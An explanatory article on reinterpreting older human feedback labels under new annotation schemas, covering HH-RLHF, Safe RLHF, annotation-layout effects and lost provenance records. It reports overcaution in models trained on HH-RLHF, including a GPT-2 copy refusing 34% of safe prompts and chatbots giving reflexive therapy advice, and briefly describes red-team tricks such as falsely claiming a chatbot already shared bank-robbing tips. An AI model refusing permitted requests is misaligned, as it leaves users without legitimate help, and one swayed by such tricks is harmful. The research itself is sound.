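# Reinterpreting Older Human Feedback Labels Under New Annotation Schemas

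## What a feedback label records and why it gets reused

A human feedback label is a recorded human judgment of an AI output or of a text, which developers use to train, check or oversee a model. The judgment is usually simple, such as picking the better of two replies to the same prompt, marking each step of a math solution right or wrong, or flagging a message as unsafe. Other researchers later want to use the same data for a purpose the original team did not have in mind, with finer or different categories, and they translate the old labels instead of asking people again. A legacy label is one that a team collected under an earlier set of categories and another team reuses under a later one. How much of the original judgment the translation preserves depends on what the label recorded.

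Many of these labels go into reward models. A reward model learns from human judgments to score AI outputs, and its usual raw material is the preference pair: two replies to one prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard method. The model gives each reply a score, r, and a formula turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a person would choose reply A over reply B:

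P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person chooses A is about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores so that the replies people chose come out as the likely choices, and developers then train a chatbot to write replies that score well. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A preference pair therefore doesn't show whether either reply was good. Lambert likewise notes that the "chosen" reply is only better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong. Later converting "chosen" to "correct" adds a judgment the annotator never recorded. A process reward model avoids this problem because it learns from marks on individual steps of a written solution and scores each step.

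Safety flags mostly feed guard models, classifiers that mark prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, often with a harm category. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a current guard model that outputs separate verdicts on the user's message and the assistant's reply, and a list of harm categories.

### A label is an answer to a question

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, compare labelling to filling in a questionnaire. Survey researchers break answering into four steps: understanding the question and its options, recalling what is relevant, forming an answer, and fitting that answer to one of the options. Much can get lost at the last step. A moderator who thinks "unkind, but hardly dangerous" and has only two options must pick one, and the dataset records only that choice.

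A label is a particular person's answer to a particular question with particular options. The permitted labels and their definitions make up the annotation schema. The annotation instructions include everything the annotators saw and heard about the task, including the question, the examples and the options. Decades of survey research, reviewed in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), have found that the wording and order of questions and options can change the answers. Label provenance is the record of who gave a label, under what instructions, and what anyone did to it afterwards.

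Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, treat annotation as a measuring instrument. An annotation team defines a concept, builds a procedure for detecting it and applies the procedure to each item. If annotators agree, the procedure is at least consistent, but they may all have misread the concept in the same way. High agreement in an old dataset is therefore weak evidence that its labels fit a new concept.

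### One reply under two schemas

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks how to keep it quiet. The chatbot names a common allergy tablet that makes dogs drowsy and suggests hiding it in a piece of meat. A moderator reads the exchange and answers the only question on the screen, "Is this reply safe or unsafe?", by pressing "unsafe".

Three years later a second team wants to train a guard model on the old data. Its schema keeps the verdict on the reply and adds a harm category (such as violence, animal cruelty or dangerous medical advice, or "none"), a severity from 0 to 4, and the user's intent (innocent, unclear or malicious). This is an ordinary schema. *FlexGuard* (2026), for example, uses five severity tiers across seven safety categories.

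| New field | If the moderator pressed "unsafe" | If the moderator had pressed "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the reply | Settled: unsafe | Settled: safe |
| Harm category | Narrowed: anything except "none" | Settled: "none" |
| Severity | Narrowed: 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Settled: 0 |
| User intent | Blank | Blank |

Intent stays blank in both columns because the moderator judged only the reply, and a reply's safety doesn't show what the user intended. An innocent question can get a dangerous answer, and a chatbot can respond safely to a would-be poisoner by refusing to help. The other rows are correct only if both teams draw the line between safe and unsafe in the same place. If the first team's instructions counted swearing as unsafe and the second team's do not, some old "unsafe" replies belong under "none" with severity 0, and even the top row is wrong for them.

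The second team, not the annotators, writes conversion rules that turn old labels into new ones. The easy rules are merges, which join several old labels into one. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) describes coarse schemas as built from a fine one in this way, either by pooling labels or by keeping one separate and combining the rest.

Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, labelled 164 research papers by how well each one reported its annotation work. Partway through, they found their labels for annotator training too fine to agree on, so they merged "interactive training", "professional training" and "prescreening with feedback" into "some training details". Every earlier judgment still had a matching category. They also added three questions that couldn't be answered from the existing labels, so the annotators had to go back to the papers.

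When a new schema splits one old label into several, a lookup table cannot determine which new label applies. For example, a 2026 proposal for OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly papers, divides the old open-access category "Green" into "Platform Open" and "Platform Public". Someone who knows only that a paper was Green cannot tell which of the two it should get. *From OA colors to observable access states* (2026) points out that some of the proposed categories have no old equivalent at all. Similarly, someone who knows only that a reply was labelled "unsafe" cannot tell how severe the problem was.

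The second team can still complete the dog record by adding a default to its rule, such as severity 3 for every old "unsafe", or by giving the exchange to a language model and storing the model's answer. Both methods produce a filled label, a new label that a default or a model supplies because no annotator gave it. In *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, GPT-4.1 supplied harm categories for texts already labeled safe or unsafe.

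A blank can also carry information. Geiger and colleagues' instructions told annotators to leave the question on crowdworker pay empty when a paper used no crowdworkers, yet some annotators entered "no". A later reader could take that "no" to mean that the paper used crowdworkers but did not disclose their pay.

The alternative to filling is re-annotation, in which people label the same items again, under the old schema or a new one. A team that cannot afford to re-annotate the whole dataset can measure how two schemas relate using a bridge sample, a set of items labelled under both. If people relabel 500 old "unsafe" replies under the new schema and give 60 of them severity 0, the team knows that about 12% of the old "unsafe" labels don't carry over, but it does not yet know why.

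*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) reports a real exercise similar to this one. Annotators took 1,275 prompts from an older safety dataset, wrote down what each user wanted and rated harm on a four-point scale. After the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful, the new labels matched the old ones for 72% of prompts. The researchers had picked prompts that were hard for a classifier, so agreement is presumably higher on ordinary prompts.

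### Three ways the meaning can change

Suppose the finished record for the dog reply reads "unsafe, animal cruelty, severity 3, malicious intent." The moderator contributed only the word "unsafe," but the whole record looks like one person's judgment.

The 3 comes from a rule the later authors wrote after deciding how bad a reply had to be, on average, before a moderator would press "unsafe". "Malicious" is a model's guess in a field that was blank, and no person has ever been asked about the user's intent. The user may have been a tired neighbour who had no idea the suggestion was dangerous.

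An unchanged "unsafe" label can also change in meaning if the definition behind it changes. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, separate three criteria that moderation datasets often combine in a single label: offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, and usable instructions for doing harm. The reply about the dog contains no offensive wording or hostility, but it does contain a method. A policy based on wording would allow it, while a policy based on usable instructions might well reject it. The old "unsafe" label doesn't record which policy the moderator had in mind.

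Bad rules, wrong model guesses and changed definitions need different treatment. A team can rewrite a bad rule and check a model's guesses against people's answers. When a definition has changed, nobody has made an error, so more careful checking will not remove the mismatch. The team has to state which definition it now uses and accept that some labels that were correct under the old definition are wrong under the new one.

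### The case for reuse

The most obvious reason to reuse old labels is that new ones are expensive. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference judgment at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of a judgment from a strong AI model at under one cent. At those prices, 100,000 human judgments cost from $100,000 to over $1 million, while the same number from a model costs less than $1,000. Even a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and many teams new to the work use AI feedback or reward models trained by others instead of collecting human judgments. Experts are even harder to get. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience, and seven said that limits such as cost and time kept them from regularly using experts.

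Flaws in the old schemas are also part of the reason older labels get reinterpreted. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) notes that categories in older safety datasets overlap under different names, and that some datasets have only a binary label. A team that now needs to distinguish rude replies from dangerous ones has no reason to keep a binary schema.

Some old labels were wrong. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble, which the moderator's case illustrates. A tired moderator may have pressed the wrong button (error), the instructions may never have mentioned animals (ambiguity), half the conversation may have been missing from the screen (an impossible task), or moderators may differ over how much a dog's welfare matters (subjectivity). The wrong kind of annotator may also have done the work, such as a language model when the project needed human opinions.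 A later team can correct only the errors without changing the question, the data or the annotators.

Human verdicts can be fragile even when no annotator has made an identifiable mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. An old majority vote therefore doesn't deserve much deference just because humans produced it. The same would be true of a new vote, so re-annotation is not a gold standard either.

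These are good arguments for reusing old data but weaker ones for converting it, because a team can sometimes reuse data without converting it. The training data in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) keep each older dataset's own labels and categories, and the model learns to work with whichever set of categories it receives. This suits a flexible guard model but is less useful to someone who needs a single consistent scale, for example to count severe cases across several datasets.

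### What the annotator meant

A claim that a conversion preserves what the annotator meant can reasonably be read in two ways. In the narrow sense, what the annotator meant is the answer they gave to the old question, such as a moderator pressing "unsafe" when the screen showed particular words and two buttons. In the wide sense, it is the answer the same person would have given to the new question.

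The narrow sense can be checked against the record, if one was kept. The wide sense has to be inferred, because it concerns an answer the moderator never gave. Sometimes the inference is reliable. If anybody had asked the moderator for a harm category, the answer would probably have been "animal cruelty". But the two senses can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the new definition reserves "unsafe" for replies likely to cause injury, and the moderator, who keeps dogs, believes that one tablet would do little harm. The moderator would then answer "unsafe" to the old question and "safe" to the new one, without any change in belief.

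There may also be no earlier answer to recover, because people often form opinions at the moment they are asked, influenced by the wording and the options, as Eckman and colleagues note. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a classic result that people sometimes choose A over B and then rate B higher, which is a problem for anyone converting preference pairs into scores. The moderator may have had no view on whether the dog reply was a 2 or a 3. Where answers vary like this, a probability distribution describes the wide sense better than any single label. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a choice someone would make in 75% of contexts can count as a real but weak preference.

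How much this matters depends on what the label was for. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models a label as the item's true value plus three kinds of error, caused by the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing conditions such as fatigue. If the true value is the same for everyone, as it is for a step in a proof, a later team can reasonably try to estimate it and ignore what the original annotator would have said. The team should then present the new label as its own judgment. The paper also allows for tasks where the true value differs from person to person. How bad it is to drug a neighbour's dog may be one of those, in which case the label's purpose was to record the moderator's own answer. A bridge sample can recover that answer only if the original moderator comes back to label again. With new annotators, the sample measures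 how the two schemas relate across a group.

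## How the question put to annotators shapes the label

HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless" reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a collection of preference pairs that Anthropic published in 2022. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, counted more than 200 models trained on it. The workers who produced its safety labels picked the more harmful of two replies, but several later papers describe the labels as choices of the "more harmless" one.

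### What Anthropic asked its workers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the pairs by having crowdworkers talk to a chatbot. After each message, the worker read two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four pairs. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or gave the chatbot a job, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

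The researchers mostly left "helpful" and "harmful" to the workers' own intuitions. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit and hard to write down, and they hoped that a large, varied dataset would make up for light checking. They chose their regular workers for the quality of their writing, not of their labels. When the researchers later labelled about 320 test pairs themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. Coin flips would give 50%, so this is roughly a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. (The researchers suspected that the sample was an unusually hard one.)

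The labels were still useful in bulk. A reward model trained on them picked the better reply in 86% of comparisons in a separate test that Anthropic wrote, on which people average 75%. Noise in individual labels can cancel out over 100,000 pairs, but that doesn't help someone who converts the labels one at a time and treats each result as a fact about a particular reply.

The helpfulness task came with some guidance, which gave "helpful" a broad meaning. The longer instructions told workers never to reward invented facts and stated that the chatbot should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so workers could choose a refusal as the more helpful response.

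The meaning of "harmful" also broadened partway through the project, when the researchers messaged their regular workers with new ideas for red-teaming. One idea was to ask for important information and count factual mistakes as harmful. After that, a worker might pick a reply as "more harmful" because it confidently stated a wrong date. A team that converts these picks to "toxic" would mislabel that reply and could not detect the mistake from the pair alone.

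The workers also recorded how strongly they preferred one reply, using a row of buttons running from A to B. The instructions for the helpfulness task told them to press a button near the middle if the replies were about equally good or bad. The researchers then dropped every pair with the weakest available preference and gave the rest equal weight. The resulting training data contain no ties and don't distinguish weaker preferences from stronger ones.

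A few of the "preferences" come from edits rather than choices between two chatbot replies. Late in the project, some workers could edit a reply, and the researchers assumed the edited version was better than the original and recorded it that way. This affected less than 10% of the final batch.

### Which reply is "chosen"

Training a reward model requires knowing which reply is better, but the red-team workers had marked the worse one. The public release therefore stores the worker's pick as "rejected" and the other reply as "chosen". Chehbouni and colleagues describe the workers as identifying the most harmful response and the "chosen" replies as the less harmful ones.

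Other measurements support this. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) reports 221 offensive words in rejected replies and 139 in chosen ones. In *SEAL* (2024), 1.1% of rejected replies contain an insult, compared with 0.4% of chosen replies. The *SEAL* figures also cover the helpfulness pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about the red-team part.

Reversing the order is logically sound when there are two replies and no ties, because the reply that is not more harmful is less harmful. But people don't always answer opposite questions in opposite ways. *Annotation Sensitivity* gives an example from survey research, in which asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements gets different results from asking whether it should "allow" them.

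In early versions of the task, Anthropic had workers provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the *least* harmful reply. Some found this confusing, and it often led to errors, so Anthropic asked for the more harmful reply instead. This probably gave cleaner labels.

The question also changed what there was to label. Each conversation continued from the reply the worker picked, so red-team conversations got steadily worse, and after the first turn both replies usually followed a bad one. The data therefore contain few examples of a chatbot handling a harmful request well. Bai and colleagues blame this for a fault in their early chatbots, which answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. They had wanted something more like a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why a request was harmful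 and try to talk the user out of it. They recommended that others training harmless chatbots ask workers to pick the better reply. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in the old data does not add the conversations that asking for the better reply would have produced.

Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 "chosen" replies from the red-team data to see how many were harmless in their own right. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. The researchers labelled each conversation themselves, and only once, so another team might get somewhat different shares, but converting "chosen" to "safe" would still mislabel a large share of harmful replies as safe.

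The failed replies also affected training. The same team trained one copy of GPT-2 on the full dataset and another on the helpfulness part alone. They picked this old model because it had no earlier safety training. The copy trained on the full dataset refused 34% of safe test prompts, while the other refused 0.1%. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the first copy's outputs, often in claims that it did not understand the question.

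### How later papers reworded the question

Within months, Anthropic itself was reporting the original wording inaccurately. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) summarises the earlier work by saying that a worker labelled the reply "deemed more helpful or harmless". It later says that the researchers had simply asked workers for the more harmless reply, though a footnote to the same passage correctly says "more harmful".

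Other papers also describe the task as choosing the more harmless response. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes workers "choosing the more harmless of a pair", and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the phrase "more helpful or harmless".

This slip does not harm ordinary reward-model training, because the public files already have the less harmful reply in the right place. It is more of a problem for someone reconstructing what the workers meant, because "more harmless" suggests they were rewarding good conduct when they were actually steering the chatbot towards bad conduct. The correct wording can also mislead, since a careful user who reads the original paper but doesn't check the files might reverse the labels a second time.

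In *Constitutional AI*, too, the instructions changed while the label kept its name. For its new tests, the researchers told workers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the request over the evasive one. The gap in harmlessness scores between a chatbot trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller than in the earlier paper. The researchers attribute this to the new instruction, which is plausible, but they had also switched to a different supplier of workers. The human preference pairs they used for training dated from the old instructions, so the training data and the tests used different definitions of "harmlessness".

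*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses the opposite storage convention. Annotators first marked each reply safe or unsafe, with safe meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 harm categories. They then ranked the two replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a "cost model" whose score is meant to rise with harm, so the cost data mark the more harmful reply as the winner.

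| Data | What the annotators did | Reply stored as "chosen" or winner |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | Picked the more helpful and honest reply | The more helpful one |
| HH-RLHF, red-teaming | Picked the more harmful reply | The less harmful one |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | Ranked the replies by helpfulness | The more helpful one |
| Safe RLHF, cost | Ranked the replies by harmlessness | The more harmful one |

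Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other answers in full. The full answer is more helpful and more harmful, so it is the winner in both datasets. Pooling the cost data with HH-RLHF and treating every winner as the better reply would train a model to give the full answer.

Safe RLHF records whether each reply is safe or unsafe, which HH-RLHF does not. Its cost model uses the usual formula for preference pairs, with costs in place of rewards, and the safety labels add a zero point that the pairs lack. Safe RLHF gives a cost of 0 to an imagined reply exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and trains the model to put unsafe replies above 0 and safe replies below it. A reply with a cost of 2 then has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88, of counting as more harmful than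 the borderline reply. With HH-RLHF's pairs alone, no cut-off would have this meaning, because nobody asked the workers where the border was.

### Five layouts for the same tweets

The HH-RLHF history suggests that the question affects the label, but it cannot show how much, because workers, chatbots and instructions all changed during the project. *Annotation Sensitivity* reports a controlled experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each of 917 annotators in the United States to one of five versions of a task that involved marking tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The versions differed only in layout, and all used the same definitions, examples and 3,000 tweets. Three people labelled each tweet in each version.

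| Version | Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | A whole batch for hate speech, then the same batch for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | A whole batch for offensive language, then the same batch for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

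Annotators using version D found a quarter more hate speech than those using version A, although the definition was the same. The researchers suspect that version A's single screen is the most common layout in practice, since it takes the fewest clicks. Version A also produced the fewest positive labels in both categories. Annotators may have ticked one box and gone straight to the next item, or seeing the two categories side by side may have made them more careful to distinguish them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

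Swapping the order of the two screens, the only difference between B and C, had little effect. It changed the share of tweets labeled offensive language by 0.3 percentage points and the share labeled hate speech by 1.4. But an earlier experiment that the paper cites found a much bigger order effect, with 46.6% of tweets marked as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. A later team therefore can't apply a standard correction for question order to old labels.

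The researchers also compared each tweet's majority label across versions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Layout is only part of the reason agreement was this low. Different people worked on each version, a majority vote of three is unreliable, and the researchers deliberately included many tweets that earlier annotators had disagreed about. The study did not have two separate groups use the same layout, so it has no baseline for how much disagreement new annotators alone would cause.

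The best evidence that layout matters little comes from the models. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, separately on the labels from each version, and tested every model on held-out tweets labelled under all five. Models had no advantage in predicting labels from the version they were trained on. If each layout had given the labels a distinct meaning, a model trained on version B, for example, should have been best at predicting version B's labels.

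The training version made only a small difference to overall performance. Across all the test labels combined, balanced accuracy (the average of a model's success rates on positive and negative cases) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The models' hate-speech predictions also agreed with each other more than the human majority labels did, with alphas of 0.75 to 0.84 for the models. Training seems to have removed much of the variation between versions.

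Someone who wants a rough hate-speech filter can therefore probably reuse labels from any of these layouts. The choice of layout matters more for reporting how much hate speech there is or converting each tweet's label. If one team had used A in 2022 and another had used D in 2025, the difference between the layouts would look just like a real rise in hate speech.

### Rating a reply or choosing between two

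Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested a bigger change of question on HH-RLHF. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs, half from each part of the dataset, in two formats. In one, a student rated a single reply from 1 to 5. In the other, the student saw both replies, picked one or neither, and said how much better it was. The same students judged the same pairs in both formats at different times, and two students covered each pair. The researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately left it undefined.

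One study found no sign that people find it easier to compare two replies than to score one, although researchers often assume they do. Two students gave the same preference for 59% of pairs when they compared the replies directly, and for 54% when the researchers inferred each student's preference from separate ratings. After correction for chance, agreement was nearly identical, at 0.40 and 0.38.

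The two formats were equally reliable, but a student's ratings implied the same preference as that student's direct choices only 60% of the time. In 28% of cases the student had a preference in one format and none in the other, and in the remaining 12% the preference was reversed. Converting ratings into preference pairs therefore reverses a person's preference less often than it creates one they would not have reported or removes one they would have. This makes the lack of ties in HH-RLHF more important, because ties are where the two formats differ most.

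Only part of that 40% mismatch seems to come from the format. Some students may have changed their minds, as people often do in such tasks. Because no student answered the same question twice, the size of the format's effect is unknown.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that two students strongly disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. A note in an old dataset that an item is "ambiguous" therefore depends on the old question as well as on the item, and a team that uses such notes to choose which labels to recheck may choose the wrong ones.

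The researchers also replaced the students with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. This altered the labels more than changing the format did. These models were small even then, so the result is a poor guide to how current models would label.

### Examples that annotators copy

Instructions usually include examples, and people imitate them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks whose test items crowdworkers had written. For each benchmark, they identified the most common word pattern in the instruction examples. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and 61% of the items workers wrote.

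In one benchmark about how long events last, all three examples in the instructions contained "how long", and so did 88% of the questions in the test set, though English has other ways to ask, such as "for how much time". To check whether the examples were responsible, the researchers ran a survey with ten participants. With examples in the instructions, 68% of the questions people wrote used "how long", compared with 38% without them. Ten people is very few, but the effect was large and a second task showed the same thing.

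A smaller model trained only on items that followed the pattern scored about 25% lower on items that did not, while a larger model from the same family scored about 8% lower. Training on all the items reduced these drops to 7% and 3%. This kind of copying may not matter much when the model is capable and the training data is varied.

These workers were writing questions, and someone who labels replies by choosing between two buttons has less room to copy. But HH-RLHF's workers wrote the prompts as well as judging the replies. The mid-project message gave them sample tricks, including falsely claiming that the chatbot had already shared tips on robbing a bank. If workers copied these tricks, the red-team data will contain too many prompts of that type, and a harm rate calculated from it will partly reflect the researchers' suggestions.

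### What to find out before converting a label

A red-team pair from HH-RLHF might have a "rejected" reply that explains how to pick a lock and a "chosen" reply in which the assistant says it doesn't understand the question. A later team converting the pair to a schema with a safety verdict, a severity rating and a helpfulness score could learn from the record only that a worker found the lock-picking reply more harmful, by more than the smallest margin the rating scale allowed.

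The "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the red-team data don't establish whether either reply was safe. Some red-team prompts were innocuous (one asked what the chatbot would write in alphabet soup), and for those both replies may be fine. Measuring severity would require the strength rating or, better, a separate question. Nobody asked the red-team workers about helpfulness.

To get this far, the team has to know the exact question and which answer the files store as the winner. It also has to know all the options annotators had, including any way to express a tie, and which answers the original researchers threw away. If the instructions changed partway through, as they did here, the team needs dates too. It also needs the rest of the conversation, because a reply that looks mild alone may continue something much worse.

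Some labels need less investigation than this. Survey researchers have found that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts, so a change of layout should affect marks on arithmetic steps less than it affects judgments of harm. A team that only wants to train a reward model on the original comparison can skip most of these questions, but it still needs to answer the one about direction.

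Labeling 100 red-team pairs by hand takes an afternoon and is enough to check whether the stored order has been read the right way round. Someone who agrees with the original workers as often as Anthropic's researchers did should match that order about 63 times if they have understood it correctly, and about 37 times if they have it backwards. With a true rate of 63%, the chance of matching 50 or fewer is below 1%. The check won't reveal what the workers thought "harmful" meant.

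## What records of the original labelling survive

HH-RLHF is unusually easy to investigate because Anthropic published a long paper about how it collected the labels. Many research papers that rely on human labels report far less. Geiger and colleagues' 2020 audit covered 164 papers about machine learning with Twitter data, mostly from a preprint server. People had labelled new data in 74 of them. In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) then drew 200 papers at random from the life sciences, physical sciences, social sciences and humanities, of which 45 had new human labels.

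| What the paper reported | 2020 audit (74 papers) | 2021 audit (45 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the labelling | 56 (76%) | 26 (58%) |
| Whether labellers had definitions or examples | 39 (53%) | 23 (51%) |
| Whether several people labelled the same item | 40 (54%) | 14 (31%) |
| A measure of agreement between labellers | 26 (35%) | 3 (7%) |
| How labellers trained for the task | 11 (15%) | 7 (16%) |
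| A link to the labelled data | 8 (11%) | 5 (11%) |

The second audit covers different fields and only papers from 2013 to 2018, so the lower figures in the second column don't show that reporting got worse. Its papers rarely report agreement between labellers, partly because few of the projects could have measured it. Only 14 of the 45 papers gave the number of people who labelled each item, and in 8 of those the number was one.

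The figures for instructions include papers that only described them, so fewer than half the papers can have printed the wording that annotators saw. Both audits covered only what papers reported, so some of the missing records may still exist unpublished.

Thin reporting matters more when other people reuse the labels. In the wider sample, 58 of the 103 papers that relied on human labels used only existing ones. Geiger and colleagues assumed that such papers have less need to describe the labelling, since readers can look it up in the original paper. But about two-thirds of the papers with new labels left more than half of the audit's questions about the labelling unanswered.

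More recent safety datasets have similar gaps. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French for *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, treating each language's part of a dataset separately. Only 6 of the 25 parts came with an agreement figure for that language. They also opened the links to the data, which Geiger's teams had not done. One repository listed 17,150 labelled Hausa tweets in a folder that did not exist. Another dataset's paper described 986 Hausa items, but only 300 could be downloaded.

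### Working out the instructions from the labels

Labelling instructions can be hard to obtain even for well-known datasets. Chang, Ferroni and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking Like an Annotator*, tried and failed to get them for three image datasets, COCO, ADE20K and OpenImages. They therefore built a system that generates instructions from the finished labels. For a category such as "motorbike", the system searches the dataset using different combinations of an example picture and a short phrase, and keeps those that best find the pictures annotators labelled as motorbikes.

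The researchers tested the system on NuImages, a driving dataset for which they had the original instructions. People picked the generated instructions 44% of the time when asked which set they would rather use for future labelling. The generated set was better than the original at finding the right pictures. This is a good result for a team that needs workable instructions, but it doesn't show that the system recovered the old ones, because a set that outperforms the originals must differ from them.

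The system also produces no examples of what to leave unlabelled. Chang and colleagues mention a dataset whose annotators were told to ignore vehicles outside the drivable area. Someone with only the labels would see unmarked cars at the roadside and might well count the missing labels as mistakes.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) did something similar for preference pairs. They showed a language model pairs of replies along with people's choices, and asked it for principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". They kept the principles that best helped a model reproduce the original choices. In a test on artificial data built from three simple rules, such as preferring cats over dogs, the inferred principles often came close to those rules. For human data, the researchers call the result a "lossy" and non-unique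 summary.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how loosely a list of inferred principles summarises people's preferences. Across three preference datasets and six model set-ups, a language model following the principles picked the reply people had preferred 64.5% of the time. Taking a majority vote across the principles gave 60.7%. The two methods used the same list but agreed on only 73% of pairs. Different lists could also reproduce the choices about equally well.

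Instructions inferred this way are a hypothesis about what annotators were told, because several instructions can fit the same labels. If every medical reply in an old dataset names a dose and carries the label "unsafe", the rule may have been "mark medical advice as unsafe" or "mark doses as unsafe". The labels can't settle which, because the rules differ only on medical replies without a dose and the dataset contains no such replies.

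Labels also reflect what annotators did, which may differ from what they were told to do. If annotators tended to favour long replies, an inferred rule may favour length even though no instruction mentioned it. Later processing of the labels can also mislead. Anthropic asked workers to pick the more harmful reply, but applying this method to HH-RLHF's red-team files would probably suggest that they had picked the less harmful one.

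Even the original instruction document may leave out some of what annotators learned. Instructions usually change during a project as annotators raise confusing cases and the organisers decide how to handle them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who answered labellers' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. A full record of that project's instructions would have to include the chat log.

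### What else goes missing

Records are also lost when a team tidies its data for release or when someone else simplifies the released files. Each loss makes it impossible to check a different kind of conversion.

| Missing record | Conversion that nobody can check |
|---|---|
| Instructions and their revisions | Carrying a category over to a new one with a similar name, such as "harmful" to "toxic" |
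| Individual votes | Turning a majority label into a degree of certainty |
| Ties and skips | Treating every recorded choice as a real preference, or every blank as "safe" |
| Preference strength | Turning pairs into scores, or keeping only the clear preferences |
| Annotator identity | Adjusting for strict annotators, or reading a label as one group's opinion |
| Dates | Applying different rules before and after a change of instructions |

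For their own experiment, Findeis and colleagues used a dataset in which four people had judged each pair. They reduced the four votes to a majority and broke ties at random, so a unanimous choice looks the same as a tie broken at random in the reduced version. The original dataset still has the individual votes, but a user who received only the reduced version could not recover them.

Some checks are possible only if the records show which votes came from the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues had to link each person's answers to test the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. A random identification number is enough for that, but inviting the same people back to answer a new question requires contact details, which a public dataset is unlikely to include.

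Ties and skips often disappear because they are awkward to analyse. HH-RLHF's training data lost its weakest preferences in this way. In their 2021 audit, Geiger and colleagues treated "unsure" and blank answers alike when calculating agreement, but also released every labeller's first-round answers, so others can try a different treatment.

Whole items can also be missing. Onuoha and colleagues describe a sentiment dataset whose makers deleted offensive posts while collecting it. Other researchers later used it as safety data. A low rate of abuse in such a dataset would be weak evidence that the people who wrote the posts were rarely abusive.

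Preference strength can be lost even when the original team recorded it. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, has four replies to each prompt, each scored by GPT-4. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a widely used version keeps the top reply as "chosen" and picks one of the other three at random as "rejected". If the scores were 9, 8, 5 and 2, the pair could be 9 against 8 or 9 against 2, and the labels would be the same. Human ratings would lose the same information if they were converted this way.

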